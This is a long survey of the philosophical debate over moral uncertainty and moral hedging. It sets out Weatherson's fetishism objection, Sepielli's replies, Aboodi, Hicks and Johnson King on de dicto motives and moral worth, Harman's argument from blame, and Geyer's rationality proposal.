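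People usually call a motive bad because a better one was available. For example, someone who acts on the norm of doing whatever is best for himself has a worse motive than if he had acted on the norm of helping the afflicted. Sepielli says a hedger's motive is not bad in this way. Weatherson and Hedden could say that it is worse than the motives of someone who was never uncertain. Sepielli replies that the hedger's motive would then be worse because of her uncertainty, not because she hedged.

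Weatherson could respond that an uncertain person can instead act directly on the things she cares about. He discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that helping him is wrong. Huck acts for the sake of Jim's freedom, and few people would call this motive reckless or fetishistic. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether honesty matters more than kindness can tell a friend the truth because the friend deserves to know it.

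This seems right about Huck, but he is lucky that his sympathies are good. Someone with bad sympathies could also act on what she cares about, and if she is unsure about morality, she may not be able to tell that they are bad. Weatherson would accept this, since he thinks people should act on the moral truth whether or not they know it. The response is also less persuasive for Martha, who has no competing moral concern and would eat the steak because she likes it. That is an innocent motive if eating steak is permissible, as Weatherson stipulates, unless there is something wrong with ignoring her own doubts. But he and Sepielli disagree about whether there is, so the leap of faith does not settle the dispute.

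### Why think harder about morality?

Almost everyone agrees that people who are unsure about a moral question should sometimes think about it more. A natural explanation is that they want to act rightly, whatever that involves. Weatherson agrees that moral inquiry is good but explains it differently. He thinks people who reflect on morality are trying to systematise their values and reconcile them where they conflict. Someone torn between honesty and kindness, for example, already cares about both and wants to know how to fit them together.

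Sepielli doubts that this avoids the problem. Presumably the aim is to reconcile one's values well, and he doesn't see how this differs from trying to find out what is good. Wanting to reconcile one's values also seems about as remote from the welfare of one's children and friends as wanting to do what is right. Weatherson's explanation also assumes that there are many separate values, which someone with substantial credence in utilitarianism may not accept.

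Sepielli's main objection is that Weatherson has explained the wrong thing. He distinguishes two claims:

- **WEAK:** It is sometimes right to deliberate about morality.
- **STRONG:** Deliberating about morality is sometimes what one subjectively should do, as a practical matter, because it is uncertain what is objectively right.

WEAK could be true merely because some people are mistaken about morality and would act better if they thought more. STRONG also applies to people whose views happen to be correct. Sepielli compares moral inquiry to research on the health effects of DHA, a fatty acid. In one sense only the researchers with false views need to do more work, but in another sense they all do, because nobody has established what the effects are. He thinks the same is true of hard moral questions, such as whether harming someone is worse than failing to prevent a similar harm.

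In defending this view elsewhere, Sepielli drew on the statistician I. J. Good's work on the value of information. In Martha's case, with the invented numbers used earlier, she orders the tofu if she hedges now, with an expected value of 0. Suppose she could settle the question before ordering, without giving anything up. There is a 0.9 chance that she would find the steak permissible and eat it, which is worth 1, and a 0.1 chance that she would find it wrong and order the tofu, which is worth 0. The expected value of inquiring first is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so inquiring is worthwhile. This calculation uses the probabilities of moral views in the same way hedging does.

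Weatherson can explain WEAK but not STRONG, because he denies that the probabilities of moral views affect what anyone should do in any important sense. He could reject STRONG, but it is very plausible. He could also make an exception for inquiry and keep his objection to hedging in action. This would be consistent, since a duty to think more about meat doesn't entail a duty to order tofu in the meantime. But he would have to give up the claim that no uncertaintist norm is true and explain why moral uncertainty matters when people decide whether to think more but not when they decide what to eat.

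### Simona's afternoon

Aboodi goes further than Sepielli, arguing that some moral inquiries require a *de dicto* motive. The argument concerns "underived" moral beliefs, which a person doesn't base on any other normative principle. Isabel, for example, thinks that keeping promises and minimising suffering each matter in their own right. If she decides that promises matter less simply because breaking one would reduce suffering, she hasn't re-examined her belief about promises. To do that, she must care about whether the belief is true.

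Mere curiosity about the truth is not always enough. Simona is a leader who must make a decision next week that could affect many people, and the right choice depends on whether equality is valuable in itself. She has always thought it is, but she is no longer certain. Her only good chance to think about it is tomorrow afternoon, and she has to set the time aside now. She is more curious, and less certain, about whether states can own property on the moon, but that question doesn't affect anything she has to do.

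Simona should spend the afternoon thinking about equality. Wanting to choose rightly next week gives her a reason to do so. If she only wants to improve her moral views, she might well think about the moon instead, even if any new view about equality would automatically give her a matching desire. A direct desire for equality doesn't help either, because it gives her no reason to ask whether equality is worth wanting. Aboodi concludes that the best response requires a *de dicto* motive, at least for people with a realistic psychology.

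Aboodi counts a broad range of motives as *de dicto*, including wanting to do what best fits all one's values and wanting to do what good deliberation would recommend, because "best" and "good" are thin terms. This creates a dilemma for Weatherson, whose account of moral inquiry seems to rely on a motive of this kind. Martha could turn down the steak from the same motive. She might think that eating steak probably fits her values best, but see a significant chance that abstaining does, and decide not to risk it. If wanting to do what best fits one's values counts as *de dicto*, then *de dicto* motives are not always bad. If it doesn't, a person can hedge without a *de dicto* motive.

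Someone might object that Simona could set the afternoon aside because she cares about the people her decision will affect and wants to treat them well. Aboodi would probably say that "well" is thin too. But this motive is directed at particular people, so it doesn't seem to alienate her from what matters. If it is *de dicto*, then Smith's criticism does not apply to all *de dicto* motives.

Weatherson could also say that concern for rightness is a good motive for inquiry but a bad one for action. Aboodi considers a similar reply on Smith's behalf, using Smith's example of a voter who changes his mind about the libertarians. But if the voter was right to reconsider his politics because he wanted to vote rightly, it would be strange if the same motive became objectionable when he voted. It would be just as strange if Martha could study the ethics of meat out of concern for doing right but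 had to set that concern aside when ordering a meal.

### Hedging and moral worth

Weatherson's ideas about motivation draw heavily on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. She thinks an act has moral worth, meaning that the agent deserves credit for it, only if the agent responds properly to moral reasons. On this view, someone who rescues a child only because rescuing is most likely to be permissible seems to deserve no credit. In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks distinguishes two possible failings in this case. The rescuer seems guilty of "apathy" because the child's distress doesn't move him, and of "zealotry" because he cares too much about whether the act is right.

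Hicks argues that hedgers need not have either failing, because obstacles to acting well can create moral reasons of their own. If a corrupt representative is blocking just laws, his constituents have a reason to vote him out or, if they can't, to find another way to get the laws passed. Some obstacles are in the agent herself. A selfish person who can't quickly become less selfish has a reason to avoid situations that bring out her selfishness. Moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, since it makes it hard to do the right thing except by accident. A person who can't resolve her uncertainty but has a safe option may therefore have a moral reason to hedge. If she hedges, she is responding to that reason, and failing to hedge may show apathy.

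Hicks also explains why wanting to do the right thing, whatever it is, can sound so bad. Anthony can't decide whether to set his cat on fire for fun and says he just wants to do the right thing. Fatima says the same when a student has plagiarised and she is torn over the grade. A fail seems fair to her, but she isn't sure it would be good for the student. Anthony is horrifying because apparently anything could count as right for him. Fatima already knows many clear cases of right and wrong, and nothing seems wrong with her motive.

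The weak point in the argument is the claim that moral uncertainty gives people moral reasons to hedge. Weatherson would deny this, and he can do so while accepting what Hicks says about corrupt representatives and selfishness. Hicks acknowledges that the paper doesn't fully defend such reasons. But it does show that someone can accept Arpaly's requirement for moral worth without having to condemn hedging.

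Zoë Johnson King defends the *de dicto* motive more directly. Weatherson chaired the committee for her dissertation, *Trying to Act Rightly* (2018). She holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent is deliberately doing the right thing. By this standard, Huck Finn's act has no moral worth, because he thinks he is doing wrong and so does the right thing only by accident. People who admire him may see this as a reason to reject her view. Martha does better by this standard if she hedges, because she knows that tofu is permissible and orders it to avoid doing wrong.

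Hedgers who have no safe option may act wrongly despite their efforts. In *At least you tried*, Field (2022) credits Johnson King with the claim that *de dicto* motivation is just as good as *de re* motivation when the agent acts rightly, and argues that it is sometimes just as good when she acts wrongly.

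## Sepielli on motives and Harman on blame as tests of a hedging rule

Even if Weatherson is right that hedging requires caring about rightness as such, and that caring about it is bad, the rule that people should hedge could still be true. Sepielli thinks Weatherson is committed to a link between bad motives and false rules, and in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* he considers two versions of it. The bad motive might be part of what makes the rule false, or it might only be evidence that the rule is false.

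### Could a bad motive make a rule false?

A bad motive can make a hedging rule false only if whether an act is right depends partly on the person's motive. Sepielli doubts that it does. He accepts that motives affect an act's moral worth, but he doesn't think they count for or against doing it, as pleasure, autonomy and flourishing do. A man who would rescue a drowning child only for the reward should still rescue the child.

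Sepielli also thinks the opposite view, that motives bear on whether an act is right, has an absurd consequence. If something bears on whether an act is right, it is acceptable for people to be moved by it. A person could then properly decide against an act because she would have done it from a bad motive. Sepielli calls this "a more twisted fetishism" than anything Weatherson describes.

This may go too far as a general claim about motives. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race wrongs her, even if he could permissibly have rejected her for another reason. But such examples don't refute uncertaintism, which is true if there is even one case in which someone subjectively should do something because of what might be right or wrong. To rule out every such case, Weatherson would have to show that the badness of the hedger's motive defeats every reason of this kind, however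 likely and however grave the possible wrong. If Martha came to think it as likely as not that eating steak is as bad as murder, her motive for ordering tofu would have to be terrible to outweigh that risk.

Weatherson could answer that there is nothing to outweigh, because the mere chance that an act is wrong is never a reason against it. But that is close to the conclusion he is trying to establish, and he would need an argument for it that didn't depend on motives.

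### Could it be evidence that the rule is false?

One moral claim can be evidence for another without explaining why the other is true. Sepielli imagines someone who is unsure whether A's use of force against B was legitimate and asks whether B would be permitted to resist. The answer may help her decide, even though A's force isn't illegitimate because B may resist it. The hedger's motive might likewise be evidence against her rule without explaining why the rule is wrong.

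If a bad motive is only evidence that the rule is false, something else makes the rule false, and an argument about motives doesn't reveal what it is. Sepielli also doubts that the motive is evidence, since he thinks that an uncertain person who takes a leap of faith instead of hedging has a motive at least as bad. He imagines a case in which everyone who acts on any practical rule necessarily does so out of concern for rightness as such. If unavoidable bad motives showed that a rule was false, all practical rules would be false in that case. It is more plausible that people would be in a sorry state but some of their rules would still be true.

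However, Weatherson may not need the difference in motive to refute the rule. He says that once people see how weak the comparison between Martha and Carla is, they will lose their reason to look for a principle of moral caution. On this reading, the difference in motive removes a reason for believing in hedging but doesn't show that hedging is mistaken. This would be a good reply to someone whose only reason was the comparison with Carla, but Sepielli says his own reason has always been different.

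### The need for guidance

Sepielli himself takes uncertain people's need for a norm they can use as a reason to believe that some uncertaintist norm is true. Martha, for example, can't use "Eat the steak if cows don't matter enough to forbid it" to guide her, because she doesn't know how much cows matter.

One might object that a thing's usefulness doesn't show that it exists. Sepielli could answer with a definition from his reply to Harman, that the subjectively right act is the agent's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. On this definition, the existence of subjective norms isn't mysterious, because some tries are better than others and the norms describe what makes them better.

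Sepielli adds that an act cannot be a person's best try unless she is sure that it is. Someone who is unsure what is right therefore cannot use "do whatever is actually right" as a guide. But she may also be unsure how to hedge, so the requirement raises Weatherson's regress problem. Sepielli replies that she can become sure which act to choose without becoming sure which rule is correct.

In Sepielli's example, someone slightly favours a moral theory that recommends act A over one that recommends act B, but more is at stake according to the second theory. She is also unsure how to deal with this uncertainty. Under one rule, she should follow the more probable theory and do A. Under another, in which she is far more confident, she should hedge and do B. If she follows the more probable rule, she does B. If she hedges between the rules, she has to compare what is at stake under each. Sepielli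 supposes that, under each rule, the recommended act has a value of 10 and the other act a value of −10. With an illustrative credence of 0.8 in hedging, the expected value of B is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and that of A is −6. She does B either way, so she doesn't have to decide how to choose between the rules.

This works because there are only two acts, one rule is much more probable than the other, and the stakes are equal. Sepielli admits that convergence is harder with more acts and more rules, though he thinks people usually divide their choices coarsely, for example into eating meat and not eating it. Even without full convergence, the rules may agree that some acts are worse than others. But for an agent like Weatherson's, who has several options and considers no rule the most probable, the rules might not agree even on that.

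Sepielli's requirement of certainty also seems too strict. A climber coming down a mountain in fog can do her best without being sure she has chosen the best route. If Sepielli relaxed the requirement, he would need convergence less, but he would lose his quickest argument that a rule about what is actually right cannot identify an uncertain person's best try.

### Harman's argument from blame

Harman's argument against uncertaintism doesn't depend on why people hedge. She begins with Anne, who gives her sick husband poison that she has every reason to believe is the cure. Anne objectively should not have given it to him, but she subjectively should have, and she is not to blame. Harman takes this to illustrate the principle that a person is blameworthy for what she does only if she subjectively should not have done it. If Anne never looked at the bottle, she may be to blame for bringing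 about the poisoning, but Harman treats that as a separate failing.

Harman then applies the principle to people who are certain of a false moral view. According to uncertaintism, what a person subjectively should do depends on her moral credences. If she puts all her credence in one view, she should do what it requires, even if the view is false and the act is terrible. By the principle about blame, she is then blameless. Harman's argument is short:

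1. Uncertaintism implies that being certain of a false moral view excuses a person who acts on it.
2. Being certain of a false moral view does not excuse a person who acts on it.
3. So uncertaintism is false.

A defender of hedging might say that her rule is only for people who are unsure. Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, replies on Harman's behalf with a different case, in which a person is divided among several moral theories that all favour the same act, and the act is in fact wrong. Under every rule for moral uncertainty, she should do it.

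Harman defends the second premise with the case of Max, who works for a Mafia family. Max believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when necessary to protect the family's financial interests, and he would be ashamed if he failed to do it. Harman considers him a paradigm of someone who deserves blame. Her opponents could say that he is to blame only for forming his beliefs carelessly. She replies that this understates his guilt, since he knows he is killing innocent people. He may also have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the arguments against him, and concluded that other people had fallen for a "wimpy" morality.

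Harman thinks Anne is blameless because she didn't know that she was poisoning her husband. Her ignorance of that fact is enough to excuse her, so her case doesn't show that moral ignorance is also an excuse. Max has no similar excuse, because he knows what he is doing to his victims.

Some philosophers would argue that Max is blameless because it is never subjectively wrong to do what one believes is permissible. Harman (2019), in *Ethics Is Hard! What Follows?*, objects that they are assuming what is in dispute. She acknowledges that her own second premise is also in dispute, but the case of Max gives it some independent support.

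In *When Is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, Harman (2017) raises a difficulty for her own view of blame. She points out that some people are blameless even though they know about the features that make their act wrong and just don't realise that it is wrong. The principle that explains why people like Max are blameworthy can't explain why these people are blameless. Harman calls this an important puzzle and leaves it unsolved, although she doesn't think it should make anyone doubt that moral ignorance generally fails to excuse.

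### Actualism and the father

Harman's alternative is actualism, the view that a person subjectively should do what the true moral theory recommends, given her beliefs about the non-moral facts. Harman can therefore accept ordinary caution. In one of her examples, a police officer has promised to practise at a shooting range but thinks there is a ten per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She should not shoot, because she might kill someone. Her belief that killing the cleaner would be wrong makes no difference to what she should do.

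In another of Harman's examples, a father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is ninety per cent sure that he is morally required to keep the promise. But he has been listening to a conservative speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he has a credence of 0.1 that the speaker is right. The speaker hasn't changed any of the father's non-moral beliefs, and the father doesn't think that women are worse drivers or less intelligent than men. If teaching her would be wrong enough on the speaker's view, hedging by expected value requires him to refuse, just as it required Martha to order the tofu. Harman thinks he should teach her. If he refuses, he treats his daughter badly because she is female, and she can reasonably resent him even if she knows that he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

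This case is more troubling for hedging than Martha's, because the father's caution harms someone else. Harman also discusses a slaveholder who is ninety per cent sure that he must beat his slaves but has begun to have doubts. Hedging rightly forbids the beating, and Harman suspects that cases like this make uncertaintism attractive. But actualism also forbids it, because the slaveholder knows what he is doing to his captives. Hedging and actualism give different verdicts when a person's doubts favour the worse act.

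Actualism also has an awkward consequence, which Harman raises in a note. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to push a green button. Arthur has many bad moral views, so he concludes that the button must do one of several things that he approves of but that are wrong. In fact it does something good. Under actualism, Arthur should not push it, since everything he thinks it might do is wrong. Harman tries to make this less strange by adding that Arthur may be blameworthy for his false moral beliefs.

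### Blame, care and fetishism

Harman reaches the same conclusion about hedging as Weatherson and also uses the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* concern. On her account, a person is blameworthy for acting wrongly if and only if the act results from a failure to care *de re* about what matters morally. Max doesn't care enough about the lives of the people he kills. Harman thinks his false belief involves the same failure, because one way of caring about the features that make an act wrong is to believe, on the basis of those features, that it is wrong.

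Harman explicitly separates this argument from the fetishism argument. She argues that some moral concern has no value because it is concern for things that don't matter morally. Max might care directly about his family's fortunes and never think about rightness. He would not be a fetishist, but Harman would still blame him.

Sepielli's defence of the hedger's motives therefore doesn't answer Harman, and in the father's case it seems to make the problem worse. If the father hedged out of direct concern for whatever might matter, as Sepielli thinks hedgers can, he would care a little about keeping women in their place. Most people would think better of him if he merely wanted to do the right thing.

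Weatherson draws on Harman when he discusses people with badly mistaken beliefs. In one example, Hannah takes her spouse to a nice restaurant for their anniversary, but the restaurant has received bad supplies that day and her spouse becomes very sick. In another, which Weatherson credits to Harman (2011), Hannibal is a sexist father in the 1950s who saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, so she can't afford college. Weatherson thinks that when they discover their mistakes, Hannah should feel sorry for her spouse but needn't reproach herself. Hannibal should feel ashamed and guilty, although his attitudes were sincere and common at the time. Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* argues against Gideon Rosen's view that a person who acts wrongly believing he is doing nothing wrong is often blameless.

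Weatherson uses the contrast between Hannah and Hannibal to answer the objection that moral recklessness is subjectively wrong even if it isn't objectively wrong. Both made things worse, and both did what seemed good to them. Since only Hannibal has something to feel guilty about, Weatherson concludes that one kind of wrongness is neither wholly objective nor wholly subjective.

He also has a fallback argument in case moral ignorance sometimes excuses people. Even philosophers who think it does, such as Susan Wolf and Cheshire Calhoun, limit the excuse to special circumstances, and a wrongdoer may be unable to tell whether they apply to him. An excuse also differs from a defence, because someone who needs an excuse has done something wrong. So even if Hannibal's upbringing excused him, it would not follow that he had acted as he should.

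### Sepielli's answer to Harman

Sepielli replies first that his norms depend on epistemic probabilities, not on the agent's credences. Sepielli thinks morality is about things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not about anyone's "proper role", so he puts the epistemic probability of the speaker's view at about zero, even though the father's credence in it is 0.1. Sepielli's rule therefore does not imply that the father should refuse. Sepielli also suggests that false moral beliefs excuse people only to the extent that they fit the epistemic probabilities.

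Sepielli qualifies this suggestion because a complicated theory might contain a subtle inconsistency. The theory's probability would then be zero, but a person who accepted it would have failed only in cleverness, whereas the father has failed in character. He therefore proposes that the excuse also depends on how probable it is that each thing a theory values is really valuable. This proposal may be too generous to Max, because loyalty to one's own people very probably does have some value, and Max goes wrong by giving it far too much weight.

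Harman answers a similar proposal, that people should be guided by the moral credences they are justified in having. She doubts that anyone can be justified in being certain of a view like Max's, but she thinks that even if testimony could justify his certainty, Max would still be clearly blameworthy. His belief could be blameworthy too, since a belief can be justified by the evidence and still be morally bad. She gives the controversial example of a sister who has just enough evidence to believe that her brother committed a serious crime but owes him the benefit of the doubt.

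Whether this answer counts against Sepielli depends on what epistemic probabilities are. If a person's evidence fixes them, a suitably brought-up Max could still have a high epistemic probability in favour of killing, and Harman's objection applies. But Sepielli's figure of zero for the speaker's view expresses his own confidence in it, and he could give Max's view the same figure whatever Max has been taught. He would then agree with Harman about what Max should do. However, the rule wouldn't guide the father to the right act. The father thinks there is a real chance that the speaker is right, so when he tries to follow Sepielli's rule, he refuses to teach his daughter. He can use the rule, but he misapplies it and can't know that he has. Sepielli admits that Harman may want to reject norms based on epistemic probabilities as well.

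In his second reply, Sepielli distinguishes two orders of subjective rightness. First-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of the non-moral facts and on whichever moral theory is true. Second-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of the moral theories. He thinks the two are incommensurable, so that there is no further question about what a person subjectively should do overall.

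This lets Sepielli accept much of what his critics say. He can agree that Harman's actualism correctly describes first-order rightness. Hannah's dinner was right in this sense and Hannibal's savings plan was not, which explains why only Hannibal should feel guilty. Harman also draws an analogy with reasoning, in which Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is good but still shouldn't accept the conclusions it leads to. Sepielli agrees that her reasoning is bad, since thinking it good can't make it good, but he adds that there is also something irrational about ignoring one's own view of what one's evidence supports.

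He doesn't think the two orders ever conflict from the agent's own point of view. Someone who is certain of a moral theory just does what it says. Someone who is unsure can't guide herself by first-order rightness, because she doesn't know which theory is true, so she has to turn to the second order. Observers can see conflicts that she can't, and to decide whether to blame her, they have to know which order matters. If the first order matters, Max is to blame, and uncertaintism about the second order doesn't imply otherwise. This would undermine Harman's first premise.

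Harman anticipates a move like this and says it makes uncertaintism uninteresting. In Harman's example, Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and she knows that Tom says it isn't. There is a sense in which she should believe Tom, going only by what he says, but nobody cares about that sense. Harman thinks that what people should do going only by their moral credences is equally uninteresting.

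Sepielli agrees about Nora but thinks that moral probabilities matter more than Tom's testimony, because an uncertain person needs them to work out what her best try would be. He adds that if his critics faced a serious moral question and didn't know the answer, they too would presumably consider how likely each view was to be right and try to take those probabilities into account well.

This is a good reason to think that the notion of a best try is interesting. It doesn't show that a person should always make her best try, in a sense of "should" that can compete with Harman's. When the father refuses to teach his daughter, he may be making his best try given his own moral views, but Harman can say that he should not be guided by those views.

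Weatherson could also say that trying to do what one has objective reason to do is the motive he calls fetishistic. Sepielli says that he aims to do things only insofar as there are objective reasons to do them, but that this isn't why he does them. The distinction makes sense, since a driver can aim to stay within the speed limit when her motive for driving is to see her mother. But Sepielli's uncertain agent chooses her act under the description "the best try", which makes her aim harder to separate from her motive.

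### Geyer on justification and rationality

Geyer thinks people blame Max because they assume his beliefs are unjustified. He finds it much less clear that Max would be to blame if he had grown up among people who approved of such killings and every authority he could consult had agreed with them, though some of the aversion remains. Geyer also considers Glinda, who is justifiably confident in a mistaken view about abortion. Since reasonable and well-informed people disagree about abortion, it seems harsh to blame her for acting on her view.

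Harman would say that a justified Max is still blameworthy, so she and Geyer disagree about the case itself. Glinda is the harder case for Harman, who insists that ethics is difficult and that conscientious people often get it wrong. On her account of blame, acting wrongly because of a false moral belief usually shows that a person doesn't care enough about what matters. This is much easier to believe of someone who kills for money than of someone who has thought carefully about abortion and made a mistake.

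Geyer mainly proposes that rules for moral uncertainty concern what is rational, not what is morally right. Harman's principle links moral blame to a moral "should". If hedging is only a requirement of rationality, a person can meet it and still be morally blameworthy, so uncertaintism doesn't excuse Max. The philosopher Krister Bykvist had made a similar suggestion in 2014, in terms of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue their own goals.

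Harman argued that uncertaintists are making a moral claim, because they would recommend caution even to someone who didn't care about morality. An uncertaintist who appealed only to instrumental rationality could not recommend caution to such a person, who has no moral goals to pursue. Geyer's proposal also concedes a good deal to Weatherson, since its defenders can agree that Martha does nothing morally wrong by taking a moral risk with the steak. They would still disagree with him about whether she is irrational.
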